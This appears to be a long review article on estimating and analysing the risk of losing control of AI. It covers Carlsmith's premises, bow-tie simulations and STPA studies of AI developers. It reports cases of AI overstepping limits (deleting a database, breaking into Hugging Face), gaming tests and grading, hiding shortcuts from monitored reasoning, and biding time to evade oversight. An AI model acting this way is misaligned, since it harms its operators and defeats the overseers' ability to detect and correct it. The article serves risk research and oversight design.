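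- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. The figure is a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. Since none was a Deviation, Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover Deviations. That definition is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak, because people who write scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones.

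The degrees are meant to combine the severity of the harm with its persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt. In practice the team used the same dollar estimate for both, so the scale measures cost. An AI that had not yet done any damage would score as a Deviation even if it had copied itself to places where nobody could stop it.

The table classifies four cases. The first two are real events. The third is "CyberChain Reaction", a fictional scenario that Stix and colleagues took from the literature, in which people eventually take the affected systems offline. The fourth is invented.

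| Case | Code of Practice, read literally | Permanent loss | Apollo's degree | Developer's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding AI deletes a company's database despite instructions to change nothing | Yes | No | Deviation | No |
| An AI agent told to find the cheapest option buys it without asking | Yes | No | Deviation | No |
| An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | Yes | No | Bounded | No |
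| An AI alters its developer's safety tests, and staff find out too late to prevent serious harm to the company | Yes | No | Deviation, if it costs under $1.4 billion | Yes |

Under a literal reading of the Code, the probability of loss of control this year would be 100%. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended this reading, because the Code also requires a systemic risk to have a significant effect on the European market. If the loss had to be permanent, there would be no past cases. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition, period and set of AI systems.

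### Whether the cyber method transfers

Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the cyber method breaks down for loss of control:

1. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps like MITRE ATT&CK.
2. The historical rate of catastrophic loss of control is zero.
3. Tests of propensity are too immature to be reliable inputs.

Murray and colleagues designed their method for all the systemic risks in the EU's Code, including loss of control, and they expect many of its principles to apply beyond cyber misuse. But they have tested it only on cyberattacks, and they accept that other risks may require adaptations and that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. Opinion is not settled even at SaferAI, since one of Carlucci's co-authors also works there.

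The lack of an agreed list is the least serious of the three problems, because an analyst can write one. But the analyst would have to work out the steps towards loss of control by argument, whereas MITRE compiled its catalogue from real intrusions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes pathways that range from an AI rapidly copying itself out of its developer's systems to the gradual disempowerment of people. Gradual disempowerment may have no starting event, in which case an analyst could not count "attempts" per year.

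Analysts cannot calculate uplift without a baseline. They can still estimate the total risk directly, as reactor engineers did for core melts, but they would have to rely on measurements of propensity.

The way Murray and colleagues use benchmarks fits propensity badly, because it depends on ranking tasks by difficulty and temptations have no such order. An AI that refuses to cheat for a large reward may still cheat when it is about to run out of time, so no single hardest temptation it resisted could represent its behaviour in other situations.

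The method looks more promising for the narrow definition. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, and one task in 10,000 includes a forbidden change to the company's systems. Monitoring misses 5% of those changes, and staff discover 1% of the missed ones too late to undo them:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year

These numbers are invented, but the company could estimate the real ones from its logs, from deliberately planted changes and from drills. The estimate would still be sensitive to where the AI made its forbidden changes. If it made them mainly where monitoring was weak, the share missed might be 50% instead of 5%, and the result would rise to five a year. The calculation would also leave out how often an irreversible change would lead to a catastrophe outside the company.

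Carlucci and colleagues are right about catastrophes, but Murray and colleagues make a reasonable case about smaller failures that happen often enough to be counted.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the catastrophic risk step by step predates both papers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave each premise in the argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

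| Premise: by 2070… | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
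| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise is the hardest to judge. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling the objectives that produce it, so a system may behave well in training for the wrong reasons. However, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many such problems, and thinks that active deception requires a fairly specific set of incentives. The fourth and fifth premises depend mainly on whether people respond to early failures. Carlsmith expects quite a few warnings before a trillion-dollar disaster, but is pessimistic about international coordination and the least careful developers.

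The estimate also depends heavily on how loss of control is defined. In the running product, the same beliefs give a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, which Apollo would class as at least Bounded, and a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment.

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. Using low and high values for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. Progress in AI alone could justify a rise of that size, because if the first two premises were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to 9.9%.

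### Do long chains understate the risk?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he objects partly to the argument's form, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%, so every extra premise lowers the total. Someone who is unsure and gives each premise 50% will arrive at 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six.

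People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the probabilities of later ones. If the first few stages had happened as someone described them years in advance, that would be a reason to trust the reasoning behind the whole list, so the probabilities of the later stages should rise. Finally, a catastrophe might happen without satisfying every premise.

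Carlsmith anticipated much of this. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and some outcomes do require many things to happen, which a short argument can hide. Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for catastrophes by other routes. As a check, Carlsmith also compressed the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This check is weak, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to make the two versions consistent.

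Soares also proposed reversing the argument by listing everything that must go right for humanity to survive. Survival would then look unlikely, because it would depend on a long chain of conditions. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all of them. For example, a research community that was not very competent could still make AI safe if the problem turned out to be easy. Carlsmith also doubted that the premises are as closely linked as Soares suggested, since how hard it is to make AI safe has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives.

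Some evidence suggests the bias is real. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times as high. The bias may not be the cause, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. The gap is still large enough that an analyst should ask for an overall estimate as well as one for each premise.

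However, the bias cannot explain most of the difference between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version and assigned the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Even with the same number of steps, the two estimates differ by a factor of 17. More than half of that gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the last premise, that power-seeking systems would disempower humanity. Soares expects few warning incidents that cause around a trillion dollars of damage, because an AI capable of that much damage would probably be capable of far more. Carlsmith expects failures to become more severe while people learn to contain them.

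The superforecasters' answers show the same main point of disagreement. Their first four probabilities imply a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%, but they gave the fifth premise 5%, while Carlsmith gave it 40%. Evidence about how well people contain serious AI failures would therefore help resolve the disagreement more than rearranging the premises would.

That containment depends on feedback, which a chain of any length has trouble representing. According to EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, people increasingly need AI to help them oversee AI. As long as they catch and fix uncooperative behaviour, the AI keeps helping them with this. If they fall behind, they lose the help they need to catch up. A small early difference could then decide the outcome, and a single fixed probability for "people respond adequately" would not capture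 this.

### A simulation with borrowed probabilities

A preprint from June 2026 replaces the chain with a bow-tie, a diagram that joins a fault tree and an event tree at the unwanted event. The left side shows six threats that could cause people to lose control of advanced AI by 2070, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The right side shows six consequences, with barriers that might limit them. For deceptive AI, the most likely values are a 20% chance that the threat arises and chances of 60%, 50% and 45% that the three barriers fail. Multiplying these gives a 2.7% chance of losing control this way. Adding the probabilities for all six threats gives about 12.4%.

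The preprint then gives every input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which produces a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. This interval is narrow for an event that has never happened. The reason is that the simulation draws its 23 inputs for the left side independently, so an input that comes out too high is usually offset by another that comes out too low. If the experts behind the numbers share a bias, their errors will not cancel. The total is 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and 30% with every input at the top.

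Many of the inputs also have weak support. According to the preprint's appendix, no source gives the failure rate for several of the barriers, and the figures used are inferences. The preprint supports its failure rate for alignment techniques with Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise, which is an estimate of something different. Published expert estimates, including Carlsmith's, helped to supply the inputs, so some agreement with them was inevitable, but the preprint treats that agreement as reassuring.

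The estimate also depends on the definition of loss of control. One of the six threats is people weaponising an AI that does what they want, which most definitions would class as misuse rather than loss of control. This threat contributes about a fifth of the total, and without it the probability falls to roughly 10%.

The preprint's severity result is misleading because the low score mostly reflects the chance that control is never lost. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and cites this as evidence that the barriers on the right usually work. But its formula already multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences.

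### What an absence of catastrophes proves

If estimates built from opinion are this weak, an analyst might prefer to rely on the record, which contains a great many uses of AI and no catastrophe. Suppose testers run an AI a million times and never see a certain harmful action. If its true probability is p per run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

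(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If an AI system takes no harmful actions in a million test runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful actions is about three in a million runs. If people then use the system a billion times a year, that limit corresponds to 3,000 harmful actions a year. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. To bring the limit down to one a year, testers would need three billion runs without a harmful action.

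*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the answer also depends on the school of statistics. A frequentist may assign a probability of zero to an event absent from the data. A Bayesian starts from a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and so never reaches zero. If the prior treats every probability as equally likely, a million runs without the event leave an expected rate of about one in a million, or 1,000 events in a billion uses. Someone whose prior averaged one in 100 million might still expect about ten after the same runs. The choice of prior changes the answer a hundredfold, and the million runs do little to show which prior was better.

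The record for catastrophes is far shorter because each trial is a year. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the same 5% standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above 53%. Even a longer record would be useless for estimating the probability of permanent loss of control, since nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

The calculation also assumes that every trial repeats the same experiment. A new model is a different system, often with new tools and wider permissions. If testers have run the new model only 10,000 times, those runs alone can't rule out a rate of three in 10,000, or 300,000 events in a billion uses. Results from its predecessor help only to the extent that the two models behave alike, which the analyst has to judge.

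Worse, a dangerous system may also produce a clean record. Carlsmith notes that an AI with long-term aims might behave well for years after release, because seizing power too early would risk detection. Its past behaviour would then reveal little about what it would do with a better opportunity. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that an absence of incidents does not show that a system is safe, because it may already have the access it needs to cause a disaster and lack only a trigger.

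Clean test records are still useful for estimating the probability of Deviations, because they put a firm limit on how often failures occur in conditions like those of the test. They are almost no use for estimating the probability of catastrophes.

### Precursors and propensity

Because there is no data on catastrophes, analysts look for precursors, smaller events that resemble the early steps of a larger one. The most striking so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

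This incident can change the structure of a risk model. An analyst can no longer give a near-zero probability to agents coordinating without permission, or treat the agents as independent. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided separately with a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have taken part, not 700. The incident doesn't supply a rate, though. 58% of the agents took part, but they influenced one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200. To estimate how often such incidents happen, an analyst would need to know how many comparable evaluations passed without one. The agents' apparent motive also had little to do with power over people, so the incident is better evidence for the early steps of Carlsmith's chain than for the fifth.

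Propensity tests have a known number of trials. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates differ so much that an average would describe none of the three systems, so a model of loss of control needs separate figures for each system.

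Even the lowest rate would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million similar tasks. But cheating on a task is much less serious than escaping human control, and nobody knows how often one would lead to the other. If one case in a thousand did, those tasks would lead to eight escapes. If one in a billion did, the expected number would be 0.000008. The cheating rate is the best-measured number in this calculation and contributes least to its uncertainty. It is more useful for comparing AI systems, or for checking whether a change in training has helped, as long as the systems do not behave differently when they recognise a test.

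*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines several such measurements. It averages an AI's test scores for misaligned motives (M), for the capability to do harm (C) and for evading monitoring (E), then multiplies the three averages:

LoC = M × C × E

An AI that scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gets a total of 0.081. Multiplying the scores reflects the reasonable idea that an AI with bad motives and great ability is still controllable if it cannot evade monitoring. But the total is not a probability, because the formula leaves out how long people use the AI, how often and for what. Averaging can also hide the worst case. If an AI shows a dangerous motive in one test out of ten and evades monitoring only in that same test, it scores 0.1 for each. With a capability score of 1, its total is 0.01, although the two occurred together in a tenth of the tests.

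Developers' reports add evidence that outsiders cannot collect, such as training records. Google reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. If the number of tests is known, an analyst can use the first finding to set an upper limit on the rate of sabotage. For example, a thousand tests without sabotage would put the limit at about 0.3% in similar conditions, with 95% confidence. But the company chooses the tests and decides what to publish, so the limit may not apply to situations more likely to elicit sabotage.

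The same Google report describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An analyst who counted only the open ones would have recorded a large improvement. A risk model should therefore estimate separately how often an AI misbehaves and how often anyone notices, since a fall in recorded cases may come from a drop in either.

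## Analysing loss of control without probabilities

Whether anyone notices an AI's misbehaviour in time depends on both the AI and the organisation around it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the likelihood and severity of losing control depend heavily on where and how people deploy a system, including what it can access and how critical the surrounding systems are. Some safety engineers study that setting directly, without probabilities. They map who controls what, what information each controller gets back and how quickly, and then look for ways the arrangement could go wrong even if every part works.

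### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which the sensors, landing legs and software all did what they were designed to do. The software had to shut down the engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors on the legs. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

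No part broke in this accident. Leveson and Thomas argue that fault trees and event trees suit pumps and valves better than software and people, because both methods assume that parts behave the same together as they do alone, don't affect one another through feedback, and fail at random. But software makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, so a failure rate for it means little.

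The argument goes a little too far, because an analyst can write "software mistakes leg movement for touchdown" in a fault tree. But that entry is hard to think of, and searching for failed parts doesn't prompt the analyst to consider it.

Carlucci and colleagues add that an event tree needs a trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Suppose 33 flagged cases arrive each week at a company whose reviewers can check 30 a week, roughly the rate that Anthropic has published for its own staff. The backlog grows by three cases a week, so after ten weeks a new case waits a week for review, and after a year it waits more than five weeks. Oversight has become much weaker without any single event that could serve as the trigger.

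### The steps of STPA

The best-known method of this kind is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and car-making. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted it to AI. In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a developer that uses AI coding agents on its own software. The developer is a composite that they reconstructed from companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, a Californian law and research on controlling AI. They assumed it already had sensible safeguards, such as automated monitoring and human review of code.

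The analysis runs in this order:

1. List the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people responsible for the system cannot accept. The study has six: loss of intellectual property, of ethical and safety standards, of reputation, of revenue, of legal compliance, and of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.
2. List the hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. This is narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's meaning, under which the ocean is a hazard. In STPA the hazard would be a boat too low in the water.
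3. Turn each hazard into constraints. The study has three for each: stay out of the hazardous state, detect it and get out if it occurs, and repair the damage if it causes a loss.
4. Draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and information running back up. Here a safety team and a software engineer both control the AI agent, and the agent in turn controls the company's code.
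5. Go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe.
6. Write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would not work.

The study's eight hazards are:

- The AI has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adopts the AI's work without an effective independent check.
- Only automated tools filter the monitoring data before a person sees it.
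- The safeguards do not match the AI's real abilities.
- The AI's task goes beyond what the company has validated it for.
- The AI acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
- The AI influences the tests, tools or data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- The company has come to depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

In the fifth step, the analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the safety team's command to stop the AI.

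| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The AI is producing harmful output and keeps running |
| Somebody gives it when it is not needed | The team stops an AI that is working normally |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team stops the AI after the harm is done |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Does not apply to a one-off command |

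The study lists 22 unsafe versions of seven commands and other control actions. A language model then drafted about 250 loss scenarios, or about 11 for each unsafe version. Carlucci and colleagues found these too detailed to use, so a second copy of the model grouped them into general types. The paper puts the number of types at approximately 30, but its table lists 35.

Many of the types would be familiar in any large organisation. Staff assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem, or have seen so many harmless alerts that they ignore a real one. Someone knows the AI should be stopped but would suffer personally for doing so. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found a similar cause in an earlier analysis of an AI research agent. In one scenario, the team responsible for shutting down the agent delays because of competitive pressure, and security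 staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers.

### A review that arrives too late

The easiest hazard to quantify is an AI outpacing its overseers. OpenAI has reported that about 30 minutes pass between the end of a coding agent's session and human review. Suppose an agent mistakenly writes code that will corrupt customer records as soon as the company deploys it. The other times in this example are invented.

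| Minutes after the session ends | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software flags the change |
| 12 | An engineer who has not seen the flag approves the change |
| 20 | The change goes live and starts corrupting records |
| 30 | A reviewer opens the flagged case and sees the problem |
| 40 | The safety team decides to stop the agent |
| 41 | The agent stops |

For the stop command to prevent the harm, the overseers need

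time to review + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Here the left side is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 minutes and the right side is 20. The monitor raised the alarm, the reviewer understood it and the stop command worked, so an analyst who tested each separately would have passed all three. Stopping the agent at minute 41 also doesn't end the damage, because the faulty code is already running without it.

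The inequality also shows which remedies would help. A more accurate monitor would not help, because the monitor was right. Halving the wait for review to 15 minutes would cut the total to 26 minutes, still six minutes too late. Holding every flagged change for an extra 30 minutes would delay the harm to minute 50, leaving nine minutes to spare. Carlucci and colleagues' constraint for this hazard similarly requires slowing the AI down or holding back its output until the overseers catch up. Holding changes would also delay harmless ones.

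### Duties with no named holder

An STPA diagram must name every controller. Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to check whether public documents name them. Engineers normally apply STECA to the plan for a system that hasn't been built. AI developers don't publish such a plan, so the team assembled one from safety frameworks, company reports and enacted law. They divided it into 21 control relationships, each with a controller, an action, a thing controlled and a feedback channel, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

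The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they often don't identify who is responsible for them. Four duties have no named holder at all:

- keeping the policy on what the AI may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
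- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which the law requires within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent

Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that the documents name nobody with the matching power to cut back a model's use. Their table weakens this claim, because it makes the same executive responsible for decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A narrower but still important gap remains, because nobody is named to withdraw a model that is already in use.

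### How ordinary work weakens the checks

Controls can also deteriorate when everyone has a clear duty and performs it reasonably well. The team studied this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst describes the work as a set of linked activities, notes how much each normally varies, and asks what happens when several are done as loosely as is acceptable at the same time. The model of the AI developer has six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy, and it produced four patterns.

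One is drift, in which control loosens through a series of sensible decisions. Managers grant exceptions, switch off alerts that never seem to find anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Suppose code review and monitoring each miss 10% of harmful changes, independently, so 1% get past both. If pressure to work faster doubles both miss rates to 20%, the share that gets past both quadruples to 4%.

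A model upgrade can suddenly have a similar effect, because the company calibrated its monitoring to the previous model. The other two patterns concern independence. As the AI writes more of the code, tests and documentation, its own habits become the standard for judging its later work. A reviewer who reads the AI's explanation alongside its code also tends to confirm the explanation instead of examining the code independently.

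These patterns are plausible, and they give a company specific things to measure, such as the number and age of its exceptions. But FRAM is meant for work the analyst has watched, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately works against its overseers. The team discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

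### A reusable list of causes

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) is more general than an analysis of one organisation. It provides a table of causes that an analyst of any AI system can use as prompts in the last step of STPA. The table sorts the causes by the part of the control loop where the problem occurs.

| Part of the loop | Example of a cause |
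|---|---|
| The controller's rules | Managers relax a rule after a period without accidents, which may have been luck |
| The controller's understanding | Staff underestimate a new model and keep safeguards designed for weaker ones |
| The system under control | The AI pursues some of its intended goals and neglects others |
| The channels for commands and feedback | Approval procedures delay an update that everyone has agreed on |

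Readers can work through the table in either direction. Someone responsible for a particular system starts from the hazard and works back to possible causes. A policymaker starts from a property of AI, such as its speed, and follows it forward to the harm to see where a rule might interrupt the sequence.

The framework's developers tried it on a fictional intelligence agency whose AI reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. In one resulting scenario, staff come to depend on the AI and keep using its output after seeing it make mistakes. Many rows of the general table applied to this example, which is encouraging, though the same people wrote both.

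The framework covers only one simple arrangement, in which people supervise a working system that contains an AI. It leaves out the layers of management above those people, where Carlucci and colleagues found most of the missing duties. It also leaves out interactions between AI agents, which were central to July's break-in at Hugging Face. Its developers do not claim that it is complete or better than the alternatives. The two projects complement each other but are not independent, because Sean Fillingham worked on both.

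### Objections and replies

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. In some cases, there had been a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause. These results are strong evidence if they hold up, but they come from the method's developers, and the handbook gives no details of the comparisons. Finding more causes also does not necessarily make an analysis more useful.

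The most serious objection to these methods is that none of them estimates likelihood. A company with 35 types of loss scenario and a limited budget has to decide which to tackle first. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately do not rank their findings, because ranking would require records of incidents, alerts and review times that only developers have. They say that estimates based on public documents would give a false impression of precision. Mylius adds that quantitative methods can fail when an event has no precedent.

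It is reasonable for outsiders to refuse to rank the scenarios, but that doesn't help a developer's own staff, who will rank them anyway when they decide what to fix. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking findings by the losses they could lead to, which requires no probabilities. That would do little to rank the findings in this study, because seven of the eight hazards can lead to loss of human control.

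Another objection is that different analysts would get different results. Carlucci and colleagues agree, and call their study "one defensible application of each method". They reply that all such methods have this limitation, and that their purpose is to expose the analyst's judgements so that others can check them. But readers cannot tell how much the results would differ. When nine experts estimate a probability, readers can see the spread of their answers, whereas an STPA study usually presents the work of one team. Giving the same documents to two or three teams would show how much the hazards they identify overlap. Such a test is more desirable here because Carlucci and colleagues used a language model, which they warn may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

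Public documents may also give a poor picture of what companies do. Someone at each developer may well hold all four of the duties that the documents leave unassigned. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, but argue that the omission is itself a finding, especially where the law imposes the duty. This is a good reason to make developers disclose more, but only weak evidence that they are unsafe, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that they are.

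The analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects; fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

It is less clear whether a control diagram is of any use for an AI too capable for anyone to control. The December framework leaves this open, but suggests that drawing the diagram could still show designers that they should not build the system.

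Tests of the AI itself may provide some of the missing evidence on likelihood. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* found a correlation of 0.84 between its scores for 13 models and how often each model failed in contained simulations. This is promising, but the simulations were built around motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, which are also the components of the score. The score also covers only one part of the control structure, the AI. A low-scoring model could still corrupt a company's records by mistake if the review came 21 minutes too late.

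### From loss scenarios to a list of steps

Loss of control lacks a list of steps, and Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios look like a candidate for one. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the techniques for building scenarios that an analyst can then quantify.

A probabilistic model could use some of STPA's findings. The earlier estimate of 0.5 irreversible changes a year at an invented developer counted only the 50 forbidden changes that monitoring missed, and assumed that the 950 it flagged did no harm. That assumption could be wrong if review happens late, because a flagged change may go live before anyone stops it. To measure how often this happens, the developer could plant 200 harmless test changes and count how many go live before they are stopped. If 24 do, the rate is 12%, or 114 real changes a year. If 1% of those cannot be undone, they add 1.1 irreversible changes a year,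 raising the total from 0.5 to 1.6. STPA supplied none of these numbers, but it identified a route to harm that the model had left out and that, on these figures, is larger than the one already included.

The full list would be harder to use because most of the 35 types are reasons why a control might fail, and several can apply at once. MITRE's tactics, by contrast, are steps that all have to succeed. A stop command may come late both because the reviewers were overloaded and because the decision needed three signatures. Adding the two probabilities would count some delays twice, and multiplying them would treat both causes as necessary when either is sufficient. An analyst would do better to make both causes parents of a single variable, "the command comes too late", in a Bayesian network. Drift would need a network with time steps, since the backlog in week ten depends on the backlog in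 week nine.

The list also lacks a record of real cases like the one behind MITRE's catalogue. Investigators could start one using CAST, STPA's companion method for studying accidents after they happen, which uses the same kind of control diagram. If they applied CAST to each serious AI incident and recorded which of the 35 types had contributed, they would learn which types are common, which never occur and which are missing from the list. The resulting catalogue would cover failures inside companies, which happen often enough to tally. It would provide little evidence about the later premises in Carlsmith's argument, where a failure grows until people cannot recover from it.

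## Checking a risk model and deciding what it can be used for

A catalogue of failures would also give modellers something to test their estimates against. An insurer can compare a model of flood damage with the record of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has happened and records of near misses are poor. Waiting for a catastrophe to test a model would defeat the model's purpose, which is to help people avoid one. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper did not settle what standard of validation would be enough, but they identified several partial checks, each of which tests something narrower than whether the final figure is right.

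### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an input and sees how far the result moves. The clinic's event tree gave an average loss of $5,760 a year. This table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions per year | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | $2,880 to $10,080 |
| Chance that the security software fails | 20% | 10% to 30% | $3,080 to $8,440 |
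| Chance that the backup fails | 10% | 5% to 20% | $3,840 to $9,600 |
| Cost when the backup works | $20,000 | $10,000 to $40,000 | $5,040 to $7,200 |
| Cost when the software stops the intruder | $1,000 | $500 to $2,000 | $5,600 to $6,080 |

The clinic can leave the last row as it is, because even a large error there hardly matters. The analysis is more useful when it concerns a decision. Suppose a better backup would cost $3,000 a year and fail 1% of the time instead of 10%. It would save $3,456 a year, so it is just worth buying. With 0.2 intrusions a year, it would save only $1,728, which is less than it costs. The backup is worth buying only if the clinic suffers more than about one intrusion every three years, so the intrusion rate is the estimate to investigate.

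The table also shows that a model can be stable and still wrong. If a quarter of intruders hold the administrator's password, as in the earlier Bayesian network, the average loss is $11,520, which is outside every range in the table. The inputs are all correct, but the assumption that the software and the backup fail independently is wrong, and changing the inputs one at a time would not reveal the error.

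An analyst can also let all the inputs vary together and ask how much it would help to know one of them exactly. Murray and colleagues did this for their nine cyber models with a measure called Borgonovo's delta:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the total risk, f(y | Xᵢ) is the distribution once input Xᵢ is known, and E averages over the values that the input might take. The index is 0 if knowing the input would not change the distribution, and approaches 1 if it would determine the total risk. Suppose a high loss and a low loss are equally likely, and learning the number of gangs would move the chance of a high loss to either 90% or 10%. Either way, the probabilities of a high loss and a low loss each change by 0.4, so the index is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

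Murray and colleagues found that the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so research on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain. But this measure of each input's contribution depends on the ranges that the estimators gave, and an input will look unimportant if the estimators are all overconfident about it. Most of these ranges came from a language model, and Lorenz and Fritz found that such ranges are often too narrow.

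Workshop participants also suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. Jackson and colleagues accept that passing this check shows only that a model is coherent. Five personas played by one language model could pass it easily because they tend to agree with one another.

### Past losses and single steps

Cyber misuse has some recorded outcomes, so an analyst can backtest a model by running it for a past year and comparing the result with recorded losses. According to Jackson and colleagues, this is difficult because sources disagree widely, especially about damage. Estimates for the SoBig worm, for instance, ran from $500 million to $30 billion. A model that gave $5 billion might be ten times too high or six times too low, depending on the source.

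A model can also pass a check just because its estimates are vague. The 90% interval for ransomware against small firms, $9 million to $1.7 billion, would include almost any loss an investigator might report.

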